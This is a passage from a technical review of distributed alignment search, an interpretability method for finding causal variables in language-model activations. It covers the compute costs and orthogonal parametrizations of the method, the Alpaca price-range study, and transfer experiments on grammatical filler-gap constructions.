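| BLOOM-176B, one token | 14,336 | 205 million | 3.3 GB | 229,376 | 14,336 |
| Alpaca, ten tokens together | 40,960 | 1.68 billion | 27 GB | 655,360 | 40,960 |

The full rotation matrix grows quadratically with the width of the model. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) says it grows "exponentially" and describes a joint search over several tokens of a large model as impossible for that reason, but the obstacle applies only to the full matrix. In a small model, the full matrix is manageable. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) searched six tokens of GPT-2 Small together, a space of 4,608 dimensions, where a full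 rotation has 21 million entries. The results were stable for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

### Four ways to keep the matrix orthogonal

At every training step, the software has to compute an orthogonal matrix from the unconstrained numbers that gradient descent adjusts. Some methods of doing this take far more computation than others.

The matrix exponential starts from a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$ and computes

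$$R = e^A = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \dots$$

The result is orthogonal because the transpose of $e^A$ is $e^{-A}$, its inverse. In two dimensions, $A$ has one free number, the rotation angle in radians, which is 0.35 for the AND network's 20 degrees. Wu and colleagues used PyTorch's implementation of this method, which multiplies full-sized matrices several times and keeps intermediate matrices for the backward pass. For ten Alpaca tokens, each of these matrices takes 6.7 GB, so six of them, together with the training memory in the table and Alpaca's own weights, would fill an 80 GB graphics card.

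Time is less of a problem at ordinary widths. If the matrix exponential requires ten matrix products, then at width 4,096 it takes about as long as running a 7-billion-parameter model on one 80-token prompt, which is little compared with running the model on a batch of 64 pairs. But the time grows with the cube of the width, so searching ten tokens together, which makes the width ten times larger, would take a thousand times as long.

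The Cayley map uses the same kind of $A$ but replaces the series with a single linear system:

$$R = (I + A)(I - A)^{-1}.$$

It needs fewer intermediate copies, though its running time also grows with the cube of the width. It can get arbitrarily close to a 180-degree rotation but can't produce one exactly.

A product of Householder reflections, which HyperDAS uses to adjust its subspace, needs only $r$ vectors to define an $r$-dimensional subspace. Memory then grows with $dr$ and time with $dr^2$, where $d$ is the width. But the reflections must be applied one after another, which uses a graphics card inefficiently when $r$ is large.

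For a small subspace, learning only the vectors that span it takes the least compute. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained $d \times r$ matrix $V$, and a QR decomposition splits it into $V = UT$, where $U$ has orthonormal columns and $T$ is triangular. The search uses $U$ and discards $T$. *Don't be so Stief!* (2026), a paper on compressing what language models store about earlier tokens, points out that $T$ only changes the coordinates and scale within the subspace. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) repeats the decomposition at every training step. With one dimension, the decomposition reduces to dividing a vector by its length, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do.

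For a 16-dimensional subspace at width 4,096, the decomposition takes about two million operations, while multiplying two full matrices takes 137 billion. There is therefore little reason to train a full rotation when the subspace size is fixed, but Boundless DAS still needs one.

### Why gradients pass through frozen layers

The network's weights don't change, but the loss depends on its output, so the search has to know how a change at the site would affect that output. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation $h^*$. From the short form of the swap, the gradient for the rows of $R_1$ is

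$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial R_1} = R_1\,(\Delta g^\top + g\,\Delta^\top).$$

The two recorded activations give $\Delta$. Finding $g$ requires backpropagating from the output through every layer above the site, and the software must store those layers' intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them. Training a probe requires neither, because the loss depends only on the probe's prediction at the site.

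Freezing the weights still saves a lot of compute and memory. The backward pass skips the weight gradients, which make up roughly half of its work in ordinary training, and the optimizer stores no state for the model's weights. Layers below the site need only a forward pass, so a search near the output takes less compute than one near the input.

The activations at the site also stay the same throughout training, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them in every pass through the data. For 3,584 pairs of 80-token prompts at width 4,096, storing the base activations for all tokens takes about 2.3 GB in 16-bit numbers. Storing the source activations takes another 29 MB, since they are needed only at the swapped token.

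### The 2023 budget and the cost of a sweep today

For the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues trained each alignment on 20,000 examples for three epochs in batches of 64, or about 940 updates. Each of these searches took around 1.5 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. All the experiments together took roughly two weeks on two machines with eight A100s each, or about 5,400 GPU-hours, enough for some 3,600 searches. With seven layers and three seeds, adding one token position to the sweep required 21 more searches, or about 32 GPU-hours, for each high-level model.

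Later studies often use smaller datasets. *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained on 3,584 pairs for eight epochs, in batches of 16. It compared 18 combinations of training settings at a single site on one task, then used the best combination for every task. Repeating that comparison at each site would have required 18 times as many training runs per sweep. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers in text and images, also used batches of 16 and stopped exploratory runs early when they no longer improved.

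Both studies start from a random subspace within the main directions along which the activations vary. Swapping a random 16-dimensional subspace of the full 4,096 dimensions would move the activation only 0.4% of the way from base to source on average. If 100 directions cover most of the variation, starting within them raises this to about 16%.

The table below estimates the GPU time for a sweep with three token positions per layer and three seeds per site. The estimates assume 0.09 seconds per pair on an A100, the average in the Alpaca study, and ten times that for a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger searches use the data and epochs from *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The smallest search trains a single direction on 400 pairs for one epoch, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did inside their models.

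| Sweep | Searches | Pairs processed per search | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, one direction | 288 | 400 | 3 |
| 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, 16 dimensions | 288 | 28,672 | 206 |
| 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 16 dimensions | 720 | 28,672 | 5,160 |

The middle sweep would take about 26 hours on eight A100s. Newer cards are faster, but longer prompts and very small batches would increase the time. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 25 times as much GPU time because it has more layers to search and each search is slower. Its weights alone take 140 GB at 16-bit precision, so it also has to be split across several cards. HyperDAS and PLOT reduce the number of searches.

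Training one direction per site is now a common compromise. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which examines how language models interpret the parts of drug names, learned one direction per layer in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It drew 1,024 new pairs for each epoch, which makes memorizing particular pairs harder. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses one-dimensional subspaces.

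A failed search can be hard to interpret when it used little data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained a full rotation at width 4,096, which has 8.4 million free parameters, on only 1,024 pairs. The Alpaca study used about twenty times as many pairs. The two searches for a linear carry variable may therefore have failed because they had too little data rather than because the variable is absent.

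### Software that edits activations

*pyvene* (2024) introduced an open-source Python library of the same name for editing the activations of PyTorch models. The researcher specifies a layer, a component, the token positions and a type of intervention. For DAS, the code pauses the base run at the specified site, replaces its values in the subspace with those from the source run, and then resumes the base run. Researchers can save and share the specification. The library also supports edits at several sites, edits during text generation, and recurrent networks.

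*Penzai + Treescope* (2024) compares pyvene with TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens has its own implementation of the transformer, with marked points where users can attach functions that read or change activations. In 2024 it couldn't run efficiently across several devices. NNsight lets users write edits as ordinary code, turns them into a graph of operations, and can run that graph on remote machines. With all three tools, researchers first have to find the right activation, and names and conventions differ between model implementations. A mistake at this step can put the swap at the wrong site without crashing the program.

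Tanyel and Ayvaz released OwnEffect, a specialized tool that measures a learned direction's effect alongside the effect of copying the whole activation at the same site. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) splits each layer's computation across several graphics cards to record activations in models up to Llama-3.1-70B. An earlier single-card tool ran out of memory on that model and on Qwen3-32B. Besides recording activations, DAS needs a backward pass across the cards for training.

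### The largest models so far

Wu and colleagues argued in 2023 that Boundless DAS could run on BLOOM-176B if the model were split across cards and the rotation fitted on one, but they did not run it. As of late 2026, the largest model with a published DAS direction appears to be Qwen2.5-32B, which Tanyel and Ayvaz included in their comparison of losses. They trained single directions in it only at the last activation before the output, so the gradient didn't pass through any of the model's 64 blocks. The whole set of measurements took two hours on one B200, a newer card.

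A successful swap at that last activation doesn't show where the model computed the variable, because every influence on the answer passes through it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's full maps of layers and positions cover only models of up to 1 billion parameters, plus three tasks in four models of 7 to 9 billion. *Logical subspace in LLMs* trained subspaces at 15 depths of a somewhat larger model, the 48-layer Gemma-4-12B.

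In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) scaled the search to the 70 billion parameters of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by dropping the learned rotation. For each site, they recorded activations from 500 samples and computed their singular vectors, a fixed set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activations they account for. They then trained a mask to select which of these directions to swap. The mask has at most 500 weights, whereas a full rotation at the model's width of 8,192 would have 67 million entries. Training used 80 pairs in batches of four, for only 20 updates.

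A mask can't rotate the directions it selects from, which can make it fail on the AND network. If all four inputs are equally common, the singular vectors of the network's hidden activations lie at 45 degrees to the directions for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping one of them gives an IIA of 0.69 for $V_1$, swapping the other gives 0.81, and swapping both or neither gives 0.75. The rotation that DAS can learn gives 1.00. A low score from a mask therefore doesn't rule out that a rotated subspace would have worked.

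*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also studied a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1 70B. It found subspaces by generalized canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions that several sets of activations share. This method avoids backpropagation through the model, but it doesn't choose directions by their effect on the output. The study then removed or isolated the subspaces and compared the effects with those of doing the same to random subspaces of the same size.

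Prakash and colleagues also used NNsight and NDIF, a remote service that hosts large models, to run experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with 8-bit weights. They lacked the compute for subspace experiments on this model and on the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so they swapped whole activations instead. Those swaps can show at which layers and tokens the information affects the answer, but not whether the information has its own subspace.

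## How Alpaca decides whether a price lies in a range

Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to search a general-purpose language model. They applied it to Alpaca, a LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They used Alpaca as released, and it made quite a few mistakes on the task, whereas the equality network and BERT had been trained on their tasks until they made none.

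### A task that the model could do

Alpaca must say yes only if an item "costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars", and no otherwise, when given a price such as 3.50. All three amounts are random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. The two bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ranges. On these ranges it answered 85% of the questions correctly, averaged over more than 300 batches of 1,000.

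Wu and colleagues struggled to find a task even this suitable. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA and GPT-J and on Dolly, StableLM and Vicuna, but the models did badly on most of these tasks. The task also had to need an intermediate step. Asking only whether a price is above 2.50 would have been easier, but the result of that comparison is the answer, so there is no intermediate variable to look for.

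Alpaca gets 15% of its answers wrong, but the counterfactual labels come from high-level models that never make mistakes, so even a search that finds exactly the right subspace should usually score below an IIA of 1.00. Wu and colleagues treat 0.85 as an approximate ceiling.

### Four hypotheses and one swap

The study compared four high-level models, all of which answer every question correctly:

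- Lower bound: a yes/no variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The final step checks the upper bound and gives the answer.
- Both bounds: one yes/no variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, another whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.
- Midpoint: the variable holds the midpoint of the range. The final step compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range.
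- Whole range: one variable holds the two bounds together, and the final step checks whether the price lies between them.

Suppose the base input has a price of 1.50 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source input has a price of 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer to both is "No", because 1.50 is too low and 9.50 is too high. The lower-bound check is false in the base and true in the source. If we copy its value from the source into the base, the base passes both checks, since its upper-bound check was already true, and the counterfactual label is "Yes". Neither run gives that answer without an intervention, so copying a subspace that carried only the source's answer would wrongly produce "No".

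Copying both checks gives the base a true lower-bound check and a false upper-bound check, so the label is "No". This is a weaker test, because taking both checks from one source always gives the source's answer. Each example in the study had only one source, but the variable exchanged could differ between examples.

The midpoint and whole-range models also label this pair "No". Copying the midpoint changes it from 5.00 to 6.00. The new midpoint is 4.50 away from the base price, but half the width of the base range is only 2.50, so the price falls outside the range. Copying the whole range gives 3.50 to 8.50, which doesn't contain the base price of 1.50. Pairs like this one can distinguish the hypotheses.

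### What the search found, and where

The table gives the highest IIA over all layers, token positions and three random seeds, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| High-level model | Label when the lower check, midpoint or range is swapped in the example | Random rotation | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both bounds | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | No | 0.60 | 0.70 |
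| Whole range | No | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Of the four models, only the two with bound checks reach the level of Alpaca's task accuracy. Reporting the best seed at the best site inflates every model's score, but probably not by much. Wu and colleagues scored each search on 1,000 held-out examples, which gives a sampling error of about one percentage point. Picking the best of many scores might add two or three points, while the gap between 0.86 and 0.72 is fourteen points.

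The rejected models scored 40% and 48% of the way from a random rotation to task accuracy. Some success is expected, because the four models agree on the label for many swaps.

The IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it was in. For example, Alpaca may misjudge a base price of 4.02 against a lower bound of 4.00. If the source price is far above its own lower bound, the swap replaces a doubtful check with a clear one.

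Scores are high around layer 10 at position 75, a token or two after the price, where the model with both bounds scores 0.83. They drop at positions 76 to 79 and rise again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca has finished both checks by position 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it has to produce the answer. Attention can copy the results directly from one token to the other, so the tokens in between don't need to carry them.

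The sweep covered only every fifth layer, so the checks could have become available anywhere between layers 5 and 10. The first version of the paper reversed the layer numbers, so it shows the path upside down.

### Moving the subspaces to new prompts

A subspace that works only on the kind of prompt it was trained on might reflect a quirk of that prompt, so Wu and colleagues ran several further tests. The last column gives the correlation between each test's grid of scores, over layers and positions, and the grid from the main experiment.

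| Test | High-level model | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, used for training | Lower bound | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New range, 2.51 to 5.51 | Lower bound | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
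| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | Both bounds | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | Both bounds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the new range, they trained a subspace on prompts that all had the same two bounds, then tested it on prompts with two different bounds. A subspace that encoded whether the price was above the old lower bound of 5.49 dollars would have failed, since a price of 4.00 dollars is below that bound but above the new one.

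The new range also helps rule out the possibility that the swap carries over the whole price rather than just one check. This would be hard to notice on the training range because few prices exceed 8.49. If prices are drawn uniformly, copying the whole price gives the right label for about 83% of pairs on the training range but only 62% on the new one, far below the observed 0.95.

GPT-4 generated the irrelevant sentences, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." Adding them hardly changed the scores, although it moved the price to a different position in the prompt.

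Changing the answer words lowered the correlation more than the best score. Some of the drop came from the last token in the top three layers, since leaving those sites out raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. There, Alpaca seems to have already combined the checks with the words it is about to produce, so a subspace trained on "Yes" and "No" no longer works for other answer words.

On inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, Wu and colleagues compare the IIA of 0.71 with a task accuracy of zero and conclude that Alpaca probably uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right output. This comparison overstates the swap's effect, because a swap that does nothing can also score above zero. If Alpaca gets the base wrong and the swap does nothing, its answer is the opposite of the correct one, which matches the label whenever the swap should have reversed the correct answer. If that happens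 in half the pairs, doing nothing scores 0.5. Swapping the subspace therefore adds about 21 points on inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, compared with 38 on those it gets right. This still suggests that Alpaca uses some of the same mechanism on both.

Work on other models makes the idea of a near miss plausible. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of several open models that were comparing two numbers. The classifiers could often identify the larger number but did worse when the numbers were close, which is where one would expect Alpaca to make mistakes. However, a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

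### How strong the case for two checks is

As with the two equality models, a network that computes both checks also fits the lower-bound model. The scores of 0.90 and 0.86 are therefore not independent successes, and the difference between them isn't evidence for the smaller model. Wu and colleagues say the scores differ because aligning two variables at once is harder. They had also forced the two subspaces to have the same width.

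The evidence for the upper-bound check is weaker because there was no separate search for it. If the swaps in the larger model were split evenly between the two checks, and the lower-bound swaps still scored 0.90, the upper-bound swaps would have scored about 0.82, which is still well above chance.

As in the hand-built equality network, a high score does not settle whether the variable is a yes/no check. In the worked example, the subspace could instead hold the price minus the lower bound, which is −1.00 in the base and 6.00 in the source, and the swap would give the same answer. A graded variable is a serious alternative because *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that how much larger one number is than the other can also be read from internal states.

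Wu and colleagues did not report a search inside their subspaces like the one that found two separate words in BERT. Such a search could have tested whether, at position 75, Alpaca had already compared the price with the lower bound or had only brought the two together for a later layer to compare.

The case against the whole-range model has a different weakness. Apart from one control token just before the price, the sweep started at the price's first digit, but the prompt states the range earlier. Alpaca could store the range at those earlier tokens and read it from there when it reaches the price. Swapping activations at the price or after it would then leave the stored range unchanged. The low scores for the whole-range and midpoint models are evidence against Alpaca carrying the range or its midpoint along to the later tokens, but they provide little evidence about how Alpaca represents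 either one at the earlier tokens.

More generally, Stanford's summary of the study says that IIA can rank the proposed alignments but can't settle why one failed.

The ranking also covers only the hypotheses that someone thought of. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many other high-level models solve the task. A language model might compare whole dollars first and cents only if the dollars are equal, or it might rely on a collection of rough cues. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found evidence of such cues in comparisons of quantities with units.

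None of the four high-level models accounts for Alpaca's mistakes. A network that makes errors can reach an IIA of 1.00 only if the high-level model makes the same errors. A high-level model that ignored the cents would predict some specific errors, and comparing its IIA with 0.86 would have been informative. Wu and colleagues leave modelling Alpaca's errors to future work.

The task is also narrow, since all the transfer tests ask whether a number lies between two others and the answer is always one of two words. Boundless DAS doesn't do well on every numerical task, as the failed searches for a carry in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* show. Those scores can't be compared directly with Alpaca's, because a swap there counted as a success only if the model produced the exact new number, which is much less likely to happen by chance than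 a correct yes or no.

### Later work on the same task

Wu (2023) repeated the search for the lower-bound check in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial for the pyvene library. Training on 8,000 examples at one site (layer 15, position 80) took 23 minutes. The IIA on 1,000 held-out examples was 0.96, higher than the best score in the paper. This was a single run at a site fixed in advance, so picking the best seed afterwards can't explain the score.

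Two differences make the scores hard to compare. The tutorial's loss includes a penalty on the width of the subspace, and its model answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% in the original study. Wu doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. The tutorial isn't an independent replication, because Wu was also the first author of the original study. It also covers none of the rival hypotheses.

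Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied the same task in a newer language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Icard and Potts worked on both this study and the Alpaca one. Prices and bounds ran up to 20 dollars, and Llama answered in free text and was right 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues reused the causal model with both bounds from the earlier work and did not compare it with the other three.

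The researchers placed the lower-bound check at layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check at layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-dollar part of the price. They chose these layers by how well the subspaces predicted the model's mistakes, so the layers with the highest IIA may be different. Still, the order fits their observation that the model may skip the upper-bound check and answer "No" when the lower-bound check fails. The high-level model gives the same answer with or without this shortcut, because one failed check is enough for a "No".

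Llama processes text from left to right, so its activation at the whole-dollar part of a price can't depend on the cents that follow. If the price is 3.70 and the lower bound is 3.50, the activation at that token can't encode whether the price is high enough. For most random prices, the dollars alone determine the answer, so a variable that compares only dollars would usually have the same value as the full check. In Alpaca, the scores were best just after the price, where the activation can also depend on the cents.

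Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these variables could predict when the model is wrong. For each new question, they copied the values in the subspace for a check into several questions the model had already answered correctly, and counted how often the output matched the high-level model's prediction. Frequent agreement suggests that the model computed the check properly and that its answer to the new question is right.

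The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The table compares the swaps with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the last token of the prompt.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the checks | 0.91 | 0.86 |
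| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The probe does best on the prompts it was trained for but loses most of its advantage over chance when the currency sign changes. The swaps lose much less. A probe trained on the checks' own subspaces also falls, from 0.96 to 0.69, so finding the right variables isn't enough to explain the result. The swapping itself seems to help. The two checks help to predict errors on prompts that played no part in the search, which gives them some support beyond IIA. A rival high-level model might predict those errors equally well, but Huang and colleagues did not try one.

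## Grammatical variables found in pretrained language models

Grammatical tasks suit DAS because language models already do them well and the inputs are easy to pair. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". These two phrases form a minimal pair because they differ only in the number of the subject. A template can generate hundreds of such pairs. The high-level model needs only one variable with two values, so a single direction may be enough to represent it.

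This simplicity weakens the test, because the counterfactual label is always the word that follows the source sentence, whereas a swap in the Alpaca study could require an answer that neither run gave. At the word just before the verb, a direction that carried only the prediction "are" would pass the test as well as one that carried the subject's number. Swaps at earlier words give better evidence, because the model isn't predicting the verb there yet.

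### CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned this idea into a benchmark, *CausalGym*, whose design later studies copied. It has 29 tasks, all but one adapted from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammar tests. In the examples below, the first brackets hold the two versions of the input, and the last brackets hold the expected continuation of each.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Example |
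|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The [guard / guards] behind the managers [is / are] |
| Licensing | 7 | [No / The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown [any / some] |
| Garden paths | 6 | The infant [who was / –] brought the sandwich from the kitchen [by / .] |
| Main or subordinate clause | 4 | [While the / The] lawyers lost the plans [they / .] |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know [that / what] the uncle grabbed [him / .] |

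For each task, Arora and colleagues trained a one-dimensional subspace of the residual stream at every layer and template slot, using 400 pairs and 100 updates for each. They scored each subspace by the log odds ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which the swap raises the odds of the source's continuation over the base's. A score of 0 means the swap has no effect, and a score of 3 means it raises the odds by a factor of about 20.

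They ran the same swaps along directions found by other methods, in nine Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For Pythia-1b, they took the best slot in each layer and averaged the scores over layers and tasks. DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66, the difference between the two classes' mean activations 3.17, the first principal component 2.07 and a random direction 0.03. But DAS also did well when "dog" and "give" replaced the correct continuations. After subtracting the scores for these arbitrary labels, the probe scored 4.24 and DAS 3.34, which means much of DAS's advantage came from training on the model's output.

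Comparing DAS with copying the whole activation raises a similar doubt. In Pythia-14m, copying everything scored 1.40 on average, and DAS, which swaps only one direction, scored 3.94. On the task with "any" in the table, where this model is right only 56% of the time, the scores were 0.68 and 5.62. This means that copying everything doubled the odds of the source's word, while swapping one direction multiplied them by about 280. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same kind of overshoot with cross-entropy training.

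Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to checkpoints of Pythia-1b saved during training. In the fully trained model, the information that a sentence began with "No" moves through several words before it reaches the last verb, where the model predicts "any". At step 1,000, swaps worked mainly at the first word and the last verb. They also worked at the auxiliary verb by step 2,000 and at the word "that" by step 3,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanism forms in discrete stages. Because DAS found some effect even before training began, the changing pattern of sites is better evidence of the mechanism than the presence of an effect.

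### Testing one subspace on several constructions

In "I know what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes before it instead of in the usual place after it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" also has a gap, and according to many theories, the two constructions share an underlying structure.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used a transfer test to examine whether language models process different English filler-gap constructions in the same way (*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*).

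1. Train a direction on minimal pairs from one construction, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked".
2. Check that it works on new sentences of the same kind.
3. Take both base and source from another construction, such as "It was clear that the man liked" and "It was the boy that the man liked", and swap along the old direction without further training.
4. See whether the base now calls for a full stop instead of an object, and compare the score with scores on unrelated constructions.

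The seven constructions were two kinds of embedded question, direct questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that..."), pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was...") and topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). The two controls were subject–verb agreement and a contrast between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't. The second control had the same expected continuations as the seven constructions but no filler.

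In the main comparison, each direction was learned from all the constructions except one. At every position in single-clause sentences, transfer to the held-out construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control. The table gives the scores implied by the regression for Pythia-1.4b. "Animacy" means whether the filler is a person ("who") or a thing ("what").

| Sentences tested | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
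|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constructions, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Trained constructions, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

Transfer to a new construction is almost complete at the verb, but the direction there could encode the prediction itself. At the filler, the score halves. Changing "who" to "what" lowers it more than changing the construction does, although animacy is not part of the usual account of filler–gap sentences. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human priming experiments, where people reuse a sentence structure more easily if words recur. The expected words may also contribute, since the alternative to a full stop is usually "him" after "who" and "it" after "what".

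Boguraev and colleagues then trained on one construction at a time and tested the learned directions on the others. In a web corpus of 16,622 sentences, relative clauses occur 504 times, while pseudo-clefts and topicalization occur six times each. Directions learned from other constructions tended to transfer better to rarer constructions, and directions learned from common constructions transferred slightly better to others. They infer that a model processes rare constructions with mechanisms it learned from common, similar ones. Topicalization and relative clauses were exceptions, which they attribute to how little these two resemble the rest.

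This explanation is based on very few constructions, and the scoring complicates it. Boguraev and colleagues divided each direction's score on a receiving construction by its score on the construction it was trained on, rather than by the score of the receiving construction's own direction. A construction in which any swap has a large effect will therefore look like a good receiver.

### What a transferred direction can show

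Successful transfer is better evidence of a shared variable than two separate searches that both succeed, because the direction was learned without examples of the second construction. Later layers must respond to that direction similarly in both constructions, but the constructions need not encode the variable along the same direction. Suppose the second construction encodes it along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the learned one, and the base and source activations differ only along that second direction. The swap then moves the activation a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the way to the source's value along the second direction. At 45 degrees this is half, which may be enough to change the next word. The fraction is the same whichever construction supplies the learned direction, so the angle alone can't explain why transfer is stronger from one construction to the other than in reverse.

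Transfer also doesn't show that the same parts of the network computed the variable. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that different attention heads could write similar vectors into the residual stream. They copied the outputs of individual heads and MLP layers in Pythia-1b, without learning a subspace. The same three attention heads mattered in all seven filler–gap constructions. The important components varied across eight constructions that license words like "any", so the model seems to have no single mechanism for them.

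Increasing the output of the three heads improved accuracy on most of the filler–gap tests where accuracy could still improve in BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It also helped with agreement across intervening phrases, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally.

Kumon and Yanaka used the same components to check DAS. They trained directions with the CausalGym settings, then tested them on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and new templates. The directions failed to generalize, while copying whole components gave consistent scores on old and new sentences. Changing the learning rate or training length made little difference. They conclude that DAS had probably picked up features of its narrow training set.

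Unlike DAS, copying a component involves no training, so it can't overfit, but it transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. Its consistent results suggest that filler–gap information follows a shared route, but they don't isolate the variable. DAS failed on new vocabulary, so transfer between templates with similar words isn't enough to show that a grammatical variable is general.

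### A model trained on a child's share of language

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than any person hears or reads. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) applies the transfer test to a small model trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. It compares direct questions, which children hear often, with topicalization, which they hardly ever hear. The high-level variable is whether a filler is present.

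The directions had little effect after 1 million tokens of training, with a best-layer score of about 0.8 for questions. Scores were around 3 at 10 million tokens and began to exceed 8 only after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens, the scores were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

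Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to transfer better to the rare one, but the reverse happened. The difference disappeared in checkpoints from later in training. They acknowledge punctuation as a possible confound. It may account for some of the loss in both directions, because a question with a gap ends in a question mark and a topicalized sentence ends in a full stop. None of their four comparisons includes an unrelated construction, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer is specific to filler–gap sentences.

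They conclude that the model needs much more input than children, who show sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. The 10-million-token checkpoint corresponds to ages two to five. However, they take their threshold of 8 for a strong effect from CausalGym, which averages scores over layers, while they use the score from the best layer. The log odds ratio also grows as a model becomes more confident in the right word, so some of the rise may not reflect a change in the mechanism. The results show late growth in the effect more clearly than they show when the model acquired the variable.

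### When a gap is only partly acceptable

English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she baked cookies and won", though the two sentences have similar structures. Linguists call a phrase that blocks a gap in this way an island. People's ratings of sentences like these range continuously from bad to good.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared 25 language models with human ratings of 33 such phrases. For each phrase, they measured how much the word "what" made a model expect a gap. The correlation between this measure and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

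Boguraev and Mahowald then trained directions on ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the 33 phrases in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. The swap worked better on phrases where the model predicted a gap more strongly. They infer that these sentences use the ordinary filler–gap mechanism and that islands block it to varying degrees. Part of this correlation follows from the measure, though, because if "what" hardly changes a model's prediction after "baked cookies and won", the source and base runs will differ little even before the swap.

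To look for the blocking itself, they trained a second set of directions on pairs with different verb phrases, where the source was always an acceptable phrase and the base an unacceptable one. They trained on six phrases of each kind and held out two. The directions still worked on the held-out phrases after they subtracted the score of a control trained with flipped labels. The average position of each of the 33 phrases along these directions also tracked how strongly the model expected a gap, although most of the phrases with intermediate ratings were not used in training. This is stronger evidence than a successful swap between two extremes, because the training labels did not specify how to order the phrases in between.

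A simpler property could produce the same order. The acceptable training phrases begin with verbs such as "looked down" and "woke up", while most of the unacceptable ones begin with a verb and its object, such as "baked cookies". A classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase separated all 16 correctly. In GPT-2, the swaps already had a strong effect before the second verb, although Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the blocking to occur mainly at that verb.

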